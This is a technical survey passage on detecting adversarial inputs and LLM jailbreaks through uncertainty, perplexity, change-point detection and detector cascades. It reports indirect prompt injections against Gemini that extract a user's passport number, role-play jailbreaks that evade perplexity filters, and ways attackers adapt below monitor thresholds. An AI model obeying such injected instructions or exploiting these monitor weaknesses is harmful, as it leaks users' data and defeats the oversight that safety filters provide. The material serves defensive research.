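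They give two reasons to prefer mutual information to predictive entropy. Entropy is also high for natural but ambiguous images, which causes false alarms. An attack also lowers entropy, because raising the probability of the wrong label must lower the probabilities of the others. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy, but it can rise while the entropy falls. An ambiguous clean image might have a score of +0.5 on each of two dropout passes, which gives an entropy of 0.66 nats and no mutual information. An attacked image with scores of −2 and −5 has a lower entropy, 0.24 nats, but higher mutual information, 0.03 nats.

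Smith and Gal tested this on photographs of cats and dogs. They gave a large pre-trained network a new final layer with dropout and attacked it in three ways. The detector had to separate the attacked images from a mix of clean and noisy ones.

| Attack (ε = 5) | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum Iterative Method | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| One-step gradient attack | 0.43 | 0.56 |

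An AUROC of 0.07 means the attacked image had the higher entropy in only 7% of pairs. Entropy was therefore informative, but a router would have had to flag low entropy instead of high. That rule would have scored 0.93 against BIM, better than mutual information. But it would also have flagged the clearest photographs of cats and dogs first, and an attacker could evade it by stopping near the decision boundary, where entropy is high.

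Mutual information detected attacked images only moderately well. Against the one-step attack, its AUROC fell to 0.50, the same as guessing, when Smith and Gal left out the attacked images whose label hadn't changed. BIM changed the label on 90% of images with dropout on and 76% with it off, although they write that dropout makes a network harder to attack.

Smith and Gal attribute part of the weakness to how dropout approximates the range of plausible models. It tends to cover the models around one good solution and miss quite different solutions that fit the training data equally well. The dropout passes can then agree where a wider set of models would disagree, and these are the regions of false confidence they found among the digits. An ensemble of dropout networks covers more solutions only if its members settle on different ones, which is not guaranteed. Their evidence for the ensemble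 is a map of its uncertainty on digits rather than a test against attacks.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Those experiments used older and mostly small networks. Recent work on newer models and other tasks has found uncertainty moving in both directions.

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of an attack lowering a classifier's uncertainty. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions such as "This is a photo of a dog", so it can use labels it wasn't specifically trained on. Lu and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range, which is one brightness level in an ordinary image file. AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, cut CLIP's accuracy on small colour photographs from 88.03% to 2.54%. CLIP also tended to be less uncertain about the attacked images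 than about the clean ones. Lu and colleagues report the same trend on several other datasets.

Retraining CLIP's image encoder partly corrected the effect of attacks on the model's uncertainty. The retraining taught the model to assign similar evidence to each label before and after an attack, and uncertainty then rose with the difficulty of the input, as routing requires. Across 16 datasets, average accuracy under AutoAttack reached 30.58%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 64.45% to 54.17%.

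Other studies report that uncertainty rises under attack. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) gives an uncertainty of 0.222 for a clean image, and 0.278, 0.434 and 0.555 for attacked inputs at ε = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. These values are for illustrative images, not averages over a test set. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that dropout uncertainty on photographs of faces rose sharply under attack, and recommends it for flagging unusual inputs. *AEGIS* (2026) trains a classifier to estimate how much evidence it has for each label, an approach similar to Malinin and Gales's. The classifier's entropy was 0.23 on clean images and higher on all five types of attack tested.

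The effect on uncertainty depends on how far the attack moves the model's scores past the decision boundary, which varies with the model and the attack. The size of the perturbation does not explain the disagreement, since CLIP's uncertainty had already dropped at ε = 1/255, or about 0.004, while the landmine classifier's was still rising at 0.05, nearly 13 times as much if both measure pixels on the usual scale from 0 to 1. A test that stops on the rising part of the curve can make uncertainty look like a reliable signal when a stronger attack would lower it.

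Measuring a classifier's uncertainty only on attacks that follow its own gradient can miss errors that other attacks cause. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses, which left the networks with small, unstable gradients. Such gradients are a poor guide to which changes to an image will cause an error. Under PGD, an attack that follows the gradient, a six-layer network kept 56% accuracy on small colour photographs, compared with 5% after ordinary training. But adversarial images made for an ordinary network still fooled the reward-trained one.

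Some newer detectors work without the output probabilities. *USAD* (2026) compares the spread of a batch of inputs in a network's feature space with the spread of clean inputs. It also adds small random noise to each input and measures how much the input's features vary, since the features of an adversarial image may be less stable.

### Altered text

Text attacks change characters or words, so they can't adjust an input as finely as image attacks can. Abouzaid and colleagues measured the mean entropy change under four text attacks. They also tested these attacks on Llama 3 8B without any defence, using the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Attack success here is the share of altered inputs that the model answered wrongly.

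| Attack | What it changes | Mean entropy change | Attack success on FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | Swaps, inserts or deletes letters | +0.12 | 88.3% |
| TextBugger | Mixes character edits, lookalike characters and word swaps | +0.30 | 97.6% |
| PWWS | Replaces words with dictionary synonyms | +0.48 | 79.6% |
| TextFooler | Replaces words with others of similar meaning | +0.55 | 65.0% |

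All four attacks raised entropy on average, which supports the claim by Abouzaid and colleagues that adversarial inputs induce uncertainty. But the two most successful attacks raised it least, and TextFooler, which raised it most, succeeded least often. This is a problem for a router, because the signal is weakest for the attacks that fool the classifier most often.

Four points can't establish a law, however. If the two rankings were unrelated, a reversal at least this strong would still occur by chance one time in six. The two columns may also describe different inputs, because Abouzaid and colleagues give the success rates for FEVER but name no dataset for the entropy changes. They also describe the changes as "token-level", whereas their detector uses only the entropy of the first predicted token.

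The success rates also have to be corrected for questions the undefended model got wrong before any attack. It answered only 51.76% of FEVER questions correctly, so about 48% count as successes even if the attacker does nothing. TextBugger lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points, character edits by 40, PWWS by 31 and TextFooler by 17. The attacks rank in the same order by this measure, but TextFooler looks much weaker than it does by its 65% success rate.

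The averages also don't show how entropy changed on individual inputs. A mean rise of 0.12 could come from a small rise on every input, or from large rises on some and falls on others, as in the logistic example. The threshold for FEVER was 1.62, so if the two entropies are comparable, a rise of 0.12 would trigger the detector only for inputs already close to that threshold.

### What the signal detects

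Feinman and colleagues describe three positions an adversarial input can occupy. It may be far from the training examples of the wrong label it receives, in which case a density estimate can catch it even if the classifier is confident. It may be close to both those examples and the decision boundary, where the density looks normal but uncertainty is high. Or it may be close to those examples and far from the boundary, where both density and uncertainty look normal.

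Harmless inputs, like adversarial ones, can be near a decision boundary or far from the training data. An ambiguous digit is near a boundary, and a photograph from an unfamiliar type of camera may be far from all the training data. Entropy and the margin respond to nearness to a boundary. Mutual information and surprise adequacy are meant to respond to distance from the training data, although dropout often misses it. Neither property establishes whether an input is malicious. A message filter may be uncertain about a nurse's question on fatal doses and confident that an attack phrased like an ordinary customer request is benign. An attacker who knows which signal the router uses can search for attacks that the filter confidently classifies as benign.

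## Perplexity as a trigger for suspicious prompts

Researchers began using perplexity as a trigger for suspicious prompts because of one kind of jailbreak, in which a program searches for a string of tokens that gets a chatbot to comply with a harmful request. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely studied example, doesn't require the string to make sense, so its output usually looks like gibberish. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) proposed catching these strings by their perplexity. It found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000, according to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026).

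### Scoring a whole prompt or a part of it

A perplexity filter runs a language model over the prompt, averages the surprisal of the tokens in nats, and raises e to that average to get the perplexity. It flags the prompt if the perplexity is above a threshold.

Suppose a prompt has 180 tokens of ordinary text with an average surprisal of 3 nats, followed by a 20-token attack string with an average of 9. The total is 540 + 180 = 720 nats over 200 tokens, or 3.6 per token, so the perplexity is e^3.6, or about 37. The ordinary text alone has a perplexity of e^3, or about 20. Harmless prompts can easily differ by that much, so a threshold low enough to catch this attack would also flag many of them. For the whole prompt to reach a perplexity of 1,000, the 20 attack tokens would have to average about 42 nats each, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a billion billion per token.

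Windowed perplexity keeps ordinary text from diluting the attack string's effect on the score. The filter divides the prompt into windows of, say, 20 tokens, calculates the perplexity of each and keeps the highest. The window over the attack string scores e^9, or about 8,100, while the others score about 20. If the string lies half in one window and half in the next, however, both windows average 6 nats per token and score about 400. Overlapping windows that move one token at a time avoid this problem.

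*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both versions. It set the whole-prompt threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench, and the windowed threshold at the highest perplexity of any 10-token window in those requests. Both filters therefore let every plain request through, and they caught every prompt the optimiser produced. An operator can accept letting the plain requests through, because a chatbot's safety training should make it refuse them anyway. But a threshold based on harmful requests doesn't limit how many harmless prompts the filter flags.

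### The filter on Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter on Google DeepMind's Gemini models. In their scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email that contains an attacker's instructions to send the user's passport number elsewhere. The filter scored only the email, since that was the part the attacker controlled. The researchers set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless emails.

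Three automated attacks generated the injected instructions. Beam Search produces strings of unrelated tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) produce readable sentences. The perplexity filter detected 75% of the Beam Search injections on an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It detected none of the Actor Critic injections on either model, and none of the TAP injections on Pro. The test may have used few distinct injections, since 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16. In a separate comparison of window sizes, a 20-token window worked best and raised detection of the unreadable text to 90.5% at the same false-positive rate.

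A 75% detection rate gives less protection than it seems to. In their Gemini 2.0 test, Shi and colleagues put the injected text in a calendar entry and counted an attack as successful if the model sent out the passport number and the filter missed the injection. For each attack, they reported the injection that succeeded in the most test conversations.

| Attack | Injected text | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
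|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Unreadable | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Actor Critic | Readable | 96.8% | 65.4% |
| TAP | Readable | 100% | 99.8% |

The filter made almost no difference to Beam Search, the attack it should handle best. An attacker who generates several strings needs only one that stays below the threshold, and can then use it against many people. Similarly, the fall for Actor Critic may have occurred because the filter caught the best injection but missed a weaker one.

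The attacker in this table had not adapted to the filter. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), a perplexity threshold perfectly separated unreadable attacks from natural prompts, but attacks adapted to the filter had much lower perplexity than the natural prompts.

### Jailbreaks in ordinary language

In many jailbreaks, a person writes a story or a role for the chatbot to play and makes the harmful request part of the plot. These prompts contain no strange string. According to Pratap and colleagues, Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged that their method fails on prompts written by people.

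Pratap and colleagues measured this gap in an audit of six defences that examine or alter the input. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and GitHub, and ran them on six open-weight models. They tested the perplexity filter with a sliding window of 10 tokens at five thresholds. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

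The 3,000 records come from running the same 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds. A prompt that doesn't reach the lowest threshold can't reach a higher one, and if a single reference model does the scoring, a prompt's perplexity is the same whichever chatbot answers it. The result is therefore based on about 100 independent cases. If those were a random sample, the true detection rate could still be as high as 3%, but even that would be too low to help an operator much.

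The result also follows partly from the choice of prompts. Pratap and colleagues define the attacks they study as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, which a filter for unusual perplexity can't catch. The audit still shows that an attacker can find such prompts on public websites, without an optimiser or any knowledge of the filter.

The detector never fired, so it can't explain why the average success rate was 11.53% with the filter and 13.33% with no defence. Pratap and colleagues also write that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered another 803 records, but it isn't clear how this heuristic relates to the detector. The difference may come from the heuristic or from chance variation between runs.

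### Looking for a change along the prompt

Optimisers can also produce fluent attack strings whose average perplexity looks normal. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) proposes a detector for these strings called CPD, for change-point detection. It looks for the point in the prompt where the model's uncertainty rises and stays high.

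CPD uses the entropy of the model's prediction before each token, not the surprisal of the token that follows.

The first step is to establish what is normal for the system. Most chatbots read a fixed system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, before each user's message. CPD takes the median entropy over the system prompt and a measure of spread, which is 1.4826 times the median distance from that median. It then expresses the entropy H of each token in the user's message as a number of spreads above or below normal:

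Zₜ = (Hₜ − median) / spread

Next, it keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k)

The total starts at 0, and CPD raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. This is a standard method from industrial quality control called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The constant k slows the total's growth, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues set it to 0 in their main experiments.

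Suppose h is 10. One unexpected name might raise Z to 4 for a single token, but the total returns to zero if the following tokens are slightly below normal. If an attack string keeps Z at 0.8, the total passes 10 on its 13th token. CPD estimates where the string began from the last time the total was zero. One weakness of setting k to 0 is that random ups and downs can accumulate, so if Z behaves like independent noise with an average of zero, a long enough harmless prompt will eventually cross any fixed threshold.

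To test CPD, Alshaalan and Rodrigues combined 1,012 attacks from five automated methods with 1,012 harmless prompts, half from a multilingual question set and half from a general instruction set. They chose harmless prompts whose perplexities had the same distribution as those of three fluent attack methods. Whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51, about the same as guessing, because this matching removed the difference it depends on.

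The table compares CPD with the best windowed filter for each model. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags). With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, a detector that flags every prompt has an F1 of 0.67.

| Model | Windowed perplexity, F1 | CPD, F1 | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | CPD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
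| Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

CPD was clearly better on three models, slightly better on two and no better on Vicuna 7B. It also located the attacks more precisely. On Llama 2 7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks that triggered the alarm inside the added string, and the rest were harmless. For windowed filters, 17% to 46% of flagged prompts were attacks with alarms only inside the string.

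The improvement comes mainly from the running total, not from entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the same running total to surprisal on Llama 2 7B, F1 was 0.87, compared with 0.82 for entropy. They kept entropy because the system prompt provides a baseline for it.

CPD's advantage disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. In another test, the researchers left out one attack method when setting the threshold, then tested the detector on that method. Average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49 for CPD and between 0.47 and 0.51 for windowed perplexity, which was allowed its best window each time. These scores are lower partly because each test had far fewer attacks than harmless prompts. CPD had a small lead when k was set to −0.5, a less standard setting.

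CPD also needs a change to detect. Pratap and colleagues monitored conversations by keeping a running total of a harmfulness score, updated after each of four turns. The attacks spread a harmful request over turns that each looked innocent. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of the successful jailbreaks and in 15% of the conversations where no jailbreak succeeded. It tracked harmfulness rather than entropy, but a role-play prompt written in the same style throughout could cause the same problem for CPD. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested only strings added to the end of a request.

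### When harmless text is more surprising than an attack

Perplexity can be high for many innocent reasons. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137 under GPT-2, an older language model. Misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045, which is in the range of most GCG strings. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics can also score high, so one threshold or window size may not suit every topic. Technical jargon and languages that are rare in the model's training data cause the same problem.

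Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested detectors on a fixed set of attacks and on harmless prompts chosen to have perplexities in the attacks' range, then two and three times as high. On Llama 2 7B, the AUROC of a 15-token windowed filter fell from 0.81 to 0.67, while CPD's rose from 0.84 to 0.90. At three times the attacks' perplexity, the windowed filter flagged 99% of harmless prompts and CPD flagged 18%. The 99% is partly due to choosing the threshold with the best F1. When a detector can barely separate two groups of similar size, that threshold flags nearly everything.

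The same test had a smaller effect on the main benchmark, where the average F1 of windowed perplexity across the six models fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 and CPD's stayed at about 0.82. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also chose new thresholds for each condition, so neither test shows what happens when an operator's traffic changes and the threshold stays the same. They left Swahili and Finnish out of the Llama test because the model splits words in those languages into unusual tokens, so speakers of these languages could trigger more false alarms than the test suggests.

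### Blocking a prompt or sending it on

False alarms do less harm if the system sends a suspicious prompt to a second detector instead of refusing it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this with Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to judge whether messages are safe. They used 17,297 prompts, including 724 attacks, and chose harmless prompts whose perplexity was about three times that of the attacks. Llama Guard examined a prompt only if the first detector's score reached a threshold, and the system labelled every other prompt benign.

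| First detector | Llama Guard calls saved | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Whole-prompt perplexity | Under 0.1% | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Windowed perplexity, 5 tokens | 18.2% | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| CPD | 42.2% | 0.81 | 0.82 |

A threshold that saved 42.2% of the calls lowered recall by three percentage points, which is about 22 more missed attacks. The threshold with the highest F1 saved 22.3%. The savings on new traffic could be smaller, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose these thresholds using the same prompts they used to measure the savings.

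In the CPD arrangement, Llama Guard received 9,996 prompts. At most 724 of these were attacks, so at least 9,272 were harmless, or 56% of all the harmless prompts. A filter that blocked prompts at this threshold would refuse all 9,272. With Llama Guard making the final decision, the system wrongly flagged only about 140, judging by its precision and recall. An operator who wanted to block prompts directly would choose a stricter threshold, but even at the 18% false-positive rate from the stress test, the filter would refuse about 3,000 harmless prompts to catch about 600 attacks.

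If perplexity wrongly flags a prompt in a less common language, the user then waits about half a second, the average time Llama Guard took, instead of being refused. This works only if the second detector understands the language, so Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend checking false-positive rates separately for each language and subject.

Routing also makes a low score matter more, because a prompt that doesn't trigger the first detector never reaches Llama Guard. The role-play jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues collected would all pass a gate based on their perplexity detector, including any that Llama Guard would have caught. An operator can avoid this by running Llama Guard on every prompt and using perplexity only to request an additional check, but that saves no Llama Guard calls.

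## Escalating uncertain inputs to a stronger detector

The arrangement with CPD and Llama Guard used one threshold to decide which prompts went to Llama Guard. Many cascades use two. A detector that needs little compute classifies the clear cases, which score below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and a stronger detector handles only the inputs that score in between.

### One threshold or two

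The cheap detector gives each input x a score s(x), usually an estimated probability of attack. The operator sets a lower threshold t₁ and an upper threshold t₂, and the cascade follows three rules:

1. If s(x) ≤ t₁, label x benign and stop.
2. If s(x) ≥ t₂, label x an attack and stop.
3. Otherwise, run the strong detector on x and use its label.

The scores between t₁ and t₂ form the escalation band. With more than two detectors, each except the last has its own band. With two labels, an entropy threshold defines the same kind of band. For example, an entropy above 0.5 bits means a score between 0.11 and 0.89.

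A cascade with one low threshold escalates every input that looks at all suspicious, including those the first detector scores as near-certain attacks. Because it escalates based on suspicion rather than uncertainty, it can correct different errors than a cascade that escalates only uncertain inputs.

| Error by the cheap detector | Middle band | One low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with a middling score | Strong detector can correct it | Strong detector can correct it |
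| Benign input with a middling score | Strong detector can correct it | Strong detector can correct it |
| Benign input with a very high score | Error stands | Strong detector can correct it |
| Attack with a very low score | Error stands | Error stands |

The low threshold suits a system where wrongly refusing a user is a serious problem, because the weaker detector can't block anything by itself. However, the stronger detector can overturn a correct flag. The extra compute is usually small, since attacks are a small part of most traffic.

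### An example with 100,000 requests

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. The weak detector uses 1 unit of compute per request and the strong detector uses 100. The weak detector is uncertain about 5% of the 99,000 benign requests, or 4,950. The strong detector catches 90% of the attacks that reach it.

| Cheap detector's result on an attack | Attacks | Caught by the cascade |
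|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 800 | 800 |
| Uncertain, so escalated | 150 | 135 |
| Confidently wrong | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 935 |

The cascade escalates 150 attacks and 4,950 benign requests, which is 5.1% of the traffic. It uses 1 + 0.051 × 100 = 6.1 units of compute per request on average, compared with 100 for running the strong detector on every request. About 97% of the escalated requests are benign, so the compute depends almost entirely on how often the first detector is uncertain about benign requests.

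A perfect strong detector would catch only 15 more attacks, for a total of 950, because the other 50 never reach it. To catch more, the operator has to widen the band or improve the first detector.

Widening the band quickly increases the compute needed to catch each additional attack. Suppose a wider band includes 30 of the 50 missed attacks and another 10,000 benign requests. The cascade then catches 962 attacks and uses about 16.1 units per request. The strong detector uses about 37,000 units for each attack it catches in the added part of the band, compared with about 3,800 in the original band.

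The example so far ignores benign requests that the first detector confidently flags. If these are 1% of benign traffic, escalating only the middle band wrongly blocks 990 requests, more than the 935 attacks it catches. Escalating everything above a single low threshold would send these requests to the strong detector too, and would raise compute only to 7.9 units per request. But it would also send the 800 obvious attacks there, and if the strong detector caught 90% of them, the number of attacks caught would fall to 855. The strong detector would probably catch more than 90% of the obvious attacks, but it would have to catch all 800 to match the middle band's total.

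A cascade can also reduce the strong detector's false alarms. If the strong detector wrongly flags 2% of benign requests, it produces 1,980 false alarms when it runs on every request and 99 when it runs only on the 4,950 in the band. The actual reduction is likely to be smaller because the escalated requests are harder to judge.

### When low confidence is a good enough reason

The example assumes the strong detector is equally good on everything in the band. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the best rule without that assumption.

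Let η₁ be the probability that the cheap detector's label for an input is right, and η₂ the same probability for the strong detector. With losses set as in Chow's rule, keeping the cheap detector's label has an expected loss of 1 − η₁. Escalating has an expected loss of 1 − η₂, plus a cost c for running the strong detector. The cascade should therefore escalate when

η₂ − η₁ > c

If the strong detector is always right, η₂ is 1 and the rule becomes 1 − η₁ > c, which is Chow's rule for rejecting an input. Otherwise, the rule depends on how much more likely the strong detector is to be right on this input, η₂ − η₁, whereas a confidence threshold uses only η₁.

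Suppose c, the gain in accuracy needed to justify escalating, is 0.1. The weaker detector has a 70% chance of being right about request A, and the stronger detector has a 95% chance. For request B, the chances are 55% and 60%. Escalating A gains 0.25, which is more than c, but escalating B gains only 0.05. Because the weaker detector is less confident about B, any confidence threshold that escalates A also escalates B.

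Jitkrittum and colleagues show that confidence gives the same trade-off between error and escalation as the best rule if it ranks inputs in the same order as η₁ − η₂. This holds when the strong detector has the same error rate on every input, even if that rate isn't zero. It also holds when the strong detector does worse on hard inputs, as long as its accuracy falls more slowly than the cheap detector's. This may be why confidence often works well in practice, even though it doesn't account for the strong detector.

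They identify three situations where it can fail:

- The strong model is a specialist, accurate on some kinds of input and poor on others. Confidence then escalates inputs on which the strong model does worse than the cheap one, a problem for systems that route among specialists.
- Some labels are close to random. Both models are at chance on these inputs, so escalation uses compute and gains nothing. The undecided pair in the example based on Peale and colleagues' router is a similar case.
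- The inputs in use differ from the training data, so the cheap model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy. An attacker can bring about this kind of change deliberately.

The best rule is impractical to apply directly because finding out how the strong detector does on an input means running it, which removes the saving. Jitkrittum and colleagues avoid this by running both models once on labelled examples and training a small model to predict the benefit of escalation from the weaker model's outputs. In one version, the target for each example is 1 if only the strong model is right, −1 if only the weaker one is right, and 0 otherwise. Another version predicts the difference between the two models' probabilities for the correct label, and a third predicts the strong model's confidence.

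This learned rule helps only if the weaker model's outputs help predict the stronger model's errors. Otherwise, the rule may still escalate inputs based on the weaker model's confidence. It may also gain little when the stronger model's probabilities are exactly right and the weaker model estimates them well, because the weaker model's confidence then contains nearly everything the rule could learn.

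### Which decision the band should surround

The weaker detector's uncertainty may also be highest far from the operator's blocking threshold. Suppose an operator blocks requests only when their score exceeds 0.9. An entropy threshold of 0.5 bits escalates scores from 0.11 to 0.89. This range includes a request with a score of 0.2, which the stronger detector would have to raise above 0.9 to change the outcome, but leaves out a request with a score of 0.91, even though a small correction would reverse the decision to block it.

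Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, found the same problem in image classification. In their setting, a system labels an image and then either accepts the label or rejects it as too uncertain. The usual cascade runs a second network whenever the first one's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This helps label more images correctly overall, but it uses unnecessary compute on very uncertain images that the system will reject anyway.

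The cascade is meant to improve the decision to accept or reject a label. If the system rejects labels with uncertainty above a threshold τ, the cascade escalates only images with uncertainty close to τ. Escalating the 15% of images just below τ and the 15% just above it sends 30% to the second network, and the other 70% stop at the first. The second network changes some of the uncertainties, so the operator then has to set τ again for the whole cascade.

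Xia and Bouganis tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with deep ensembles of two networks each. They measured how many labels the system could accept with at most 5% of them wrong. Near that limit, the windowed cascade accepted about as many labels as the full pair, but used 1.23 billion operations per image instead of 2.05 billion. One network alone used about 1.03 billion, so the cascade escalated about a fifth of the images. A cascade of mid-sized networks also accepted about as many labels as a single larger network, with less than 30% of the operations.

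The gain applies only near the chosen target. Away from it, the cascade performs much like the single network, because only one network scores images outside the escalation band. An operator who moves the blocking threshold therefore has to move the band too. Accuracy over all images, both accepted and rejected, also improves less than with the usual cascade.

### Learning which errors the larger model can fix

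*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) applied a learned rule to safety filters for chatbots. The small filter is Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion parameters, and the large one has 8 billion. Both estimate the probability that a prompt, alone or together with the chatbot's response, is harmful.

They first measured how much perfect routing could improve F1. On 1,689 prompt-response pairs from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, the small filter had an F1 of 0.67 and the large filter 0.71. An oracle that used the large filter only where it was right and the small one was wrong had an F1 of 0.81. It used the large filter's answer on 5.09% of the pairs, or about 86. It beat the large filter because it kept the small filter's answer where only the small filter was right. No real router can do this, since the oracle has to know the true label and run both filters.

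SafeRoute tries to predict which inputs are in that 5%. Its router is a three-layer network that reads the small filter's internal activity at the last token. During training, the target is 1 if only the large filter is right and 0 otherwise. Since so few examples have a target of 1, Lee and colleagues used a language model to write seven paraphrases of each example. The small filter has already computed the features that the router reads, so the router adds little compute.

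The target is the same whether an escalation replaces a right answer with a wrong one or changes nothing, although the first does more harm. Jitkrittum and colleagues distinguish between these two cases.

Lee and colleagues compared the router with a rule that uses the large filter when the small filter's entropy exceeds 0.5 bits, and tested the rule both without calibration and after each of three calibration methods. The table gives the F1 for finding the inputs where only the large filter is right. On WildGuardMix, picking each input with probability one half would score about 0.09.

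| Routing rule | Average over six datasets | OpenAI Moderation dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.347 | 0.417 |
| Entropy after temperature scaling | 0.166 | 0.263 |
| Entropy after contextual calibration | 0.295 | 0.347 |
| Entropy after batch calibration | 0.202 | 0.210 |
| SafeRoute | 0.496 | 0.350 |

The learned router beat plain entropy on five datasets but did worse on OpenAI Moderation. It did worse there again, scoring 0.326 to entropy's 0.364, when Lee and colleagues switched the large filter to Granite Guardian 3. They had trained the router only on WildGuardMix, and they warn that its performance depends heavily on how well the training data represent the inputs. But unfamiliar data can't fully explain the result, because the router clearly beat entropy on other datasets it had not been trained on, such as ToxicChat.

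With two labels, none of the three calibration methods changes the order of the scores. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, and contextual and batch calibration multiply the odds by a constant. An entropy threshold of 0.5 after calibration therefore selects a different band of the original scores, which is how calibration made entropy worse. If the temperature is 2, the band from 0.11 to 0.89 on the calibrated scores corresponds to about 0.015 to 0.985 on the original ones.

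The first four rows of the table compare four bands on the same signal. The calibrated bands suited this task badly, but that does not show that calibration removed information. Lee and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 throughout, so a band chosen for the task might have come closer to SafeRoute.

Lee and colleagues argue that even a perfectly calibrated small filter can't predict which inputs the large one will get right. Their router also takes only the small filter's activity as input, but it is trained on targets that mark where the large filter did better. When they replaced the small filter's activity with features from a separate language model, the router overfitted severely. Adding the large filter's features improved accuracy but made the system slower than running the large filter on every input.

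Better routing didn't always improve detection. With Llama Guard as the large filter, SafeRoute reached an F1 comparable to the large filter's and added less delay than any of the entropy rules. With Granite Guardian, SafeRoute was faster than the entropy rules on OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench, a set of jailbreaks, but improved F1 slightly less than some of those rules. A rule that escalates too much wastes compute, but it also corrects errors that a more selective router doesn't.

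### Escalating every suspicious exchange

Anthropic uses a single low threshold in a cascade that guards its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose it.

The first design was an exchange classifier, a language model that reads the chatbot's answer together with the user's prompt while the chatbot is still writing. Reading both makes it harder to hide a harmful answer in code words that only the prompt explains. But this classifier used 50% more compute than the filters it replaced.

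Their first cascade put a smaller classifier in front of a strong one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. They set the smaller classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in internal test data, and it escalated about 10% of traffic.

The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute as the strong one, which limited the savings. By the cascade formula, the average is 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the strong classifier on everything. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of that average, so escalating nothing would reduce compute by only another 23%. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but a more efficient strong classifier gave a threefold saving by itself, so the cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8.

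The next version replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activity. Claude computes this activity anyway while it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison using Google's open Gemma models, a probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion.

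In this version, the strong classifier's verdict doesn't simply replace the probe's. The cascade combines their log-odds:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

If the probe gives +3 and the classifier gives −2, the result is 0.75, so a system with a threshold of 0 would still flag the exchange. A mildly negative score from the strong detector can't cancel a high score from the probe, which reduces the risk of missing obvious attacks, as in the 100,000-request example. Averaging works best when the two detectors make different mistakes. On attacks written by human testers, the probe's scores matched the strong classifier's less closely than the smaller classifier's scores did.

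| System | Compute compared with the older filters | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a smaller classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

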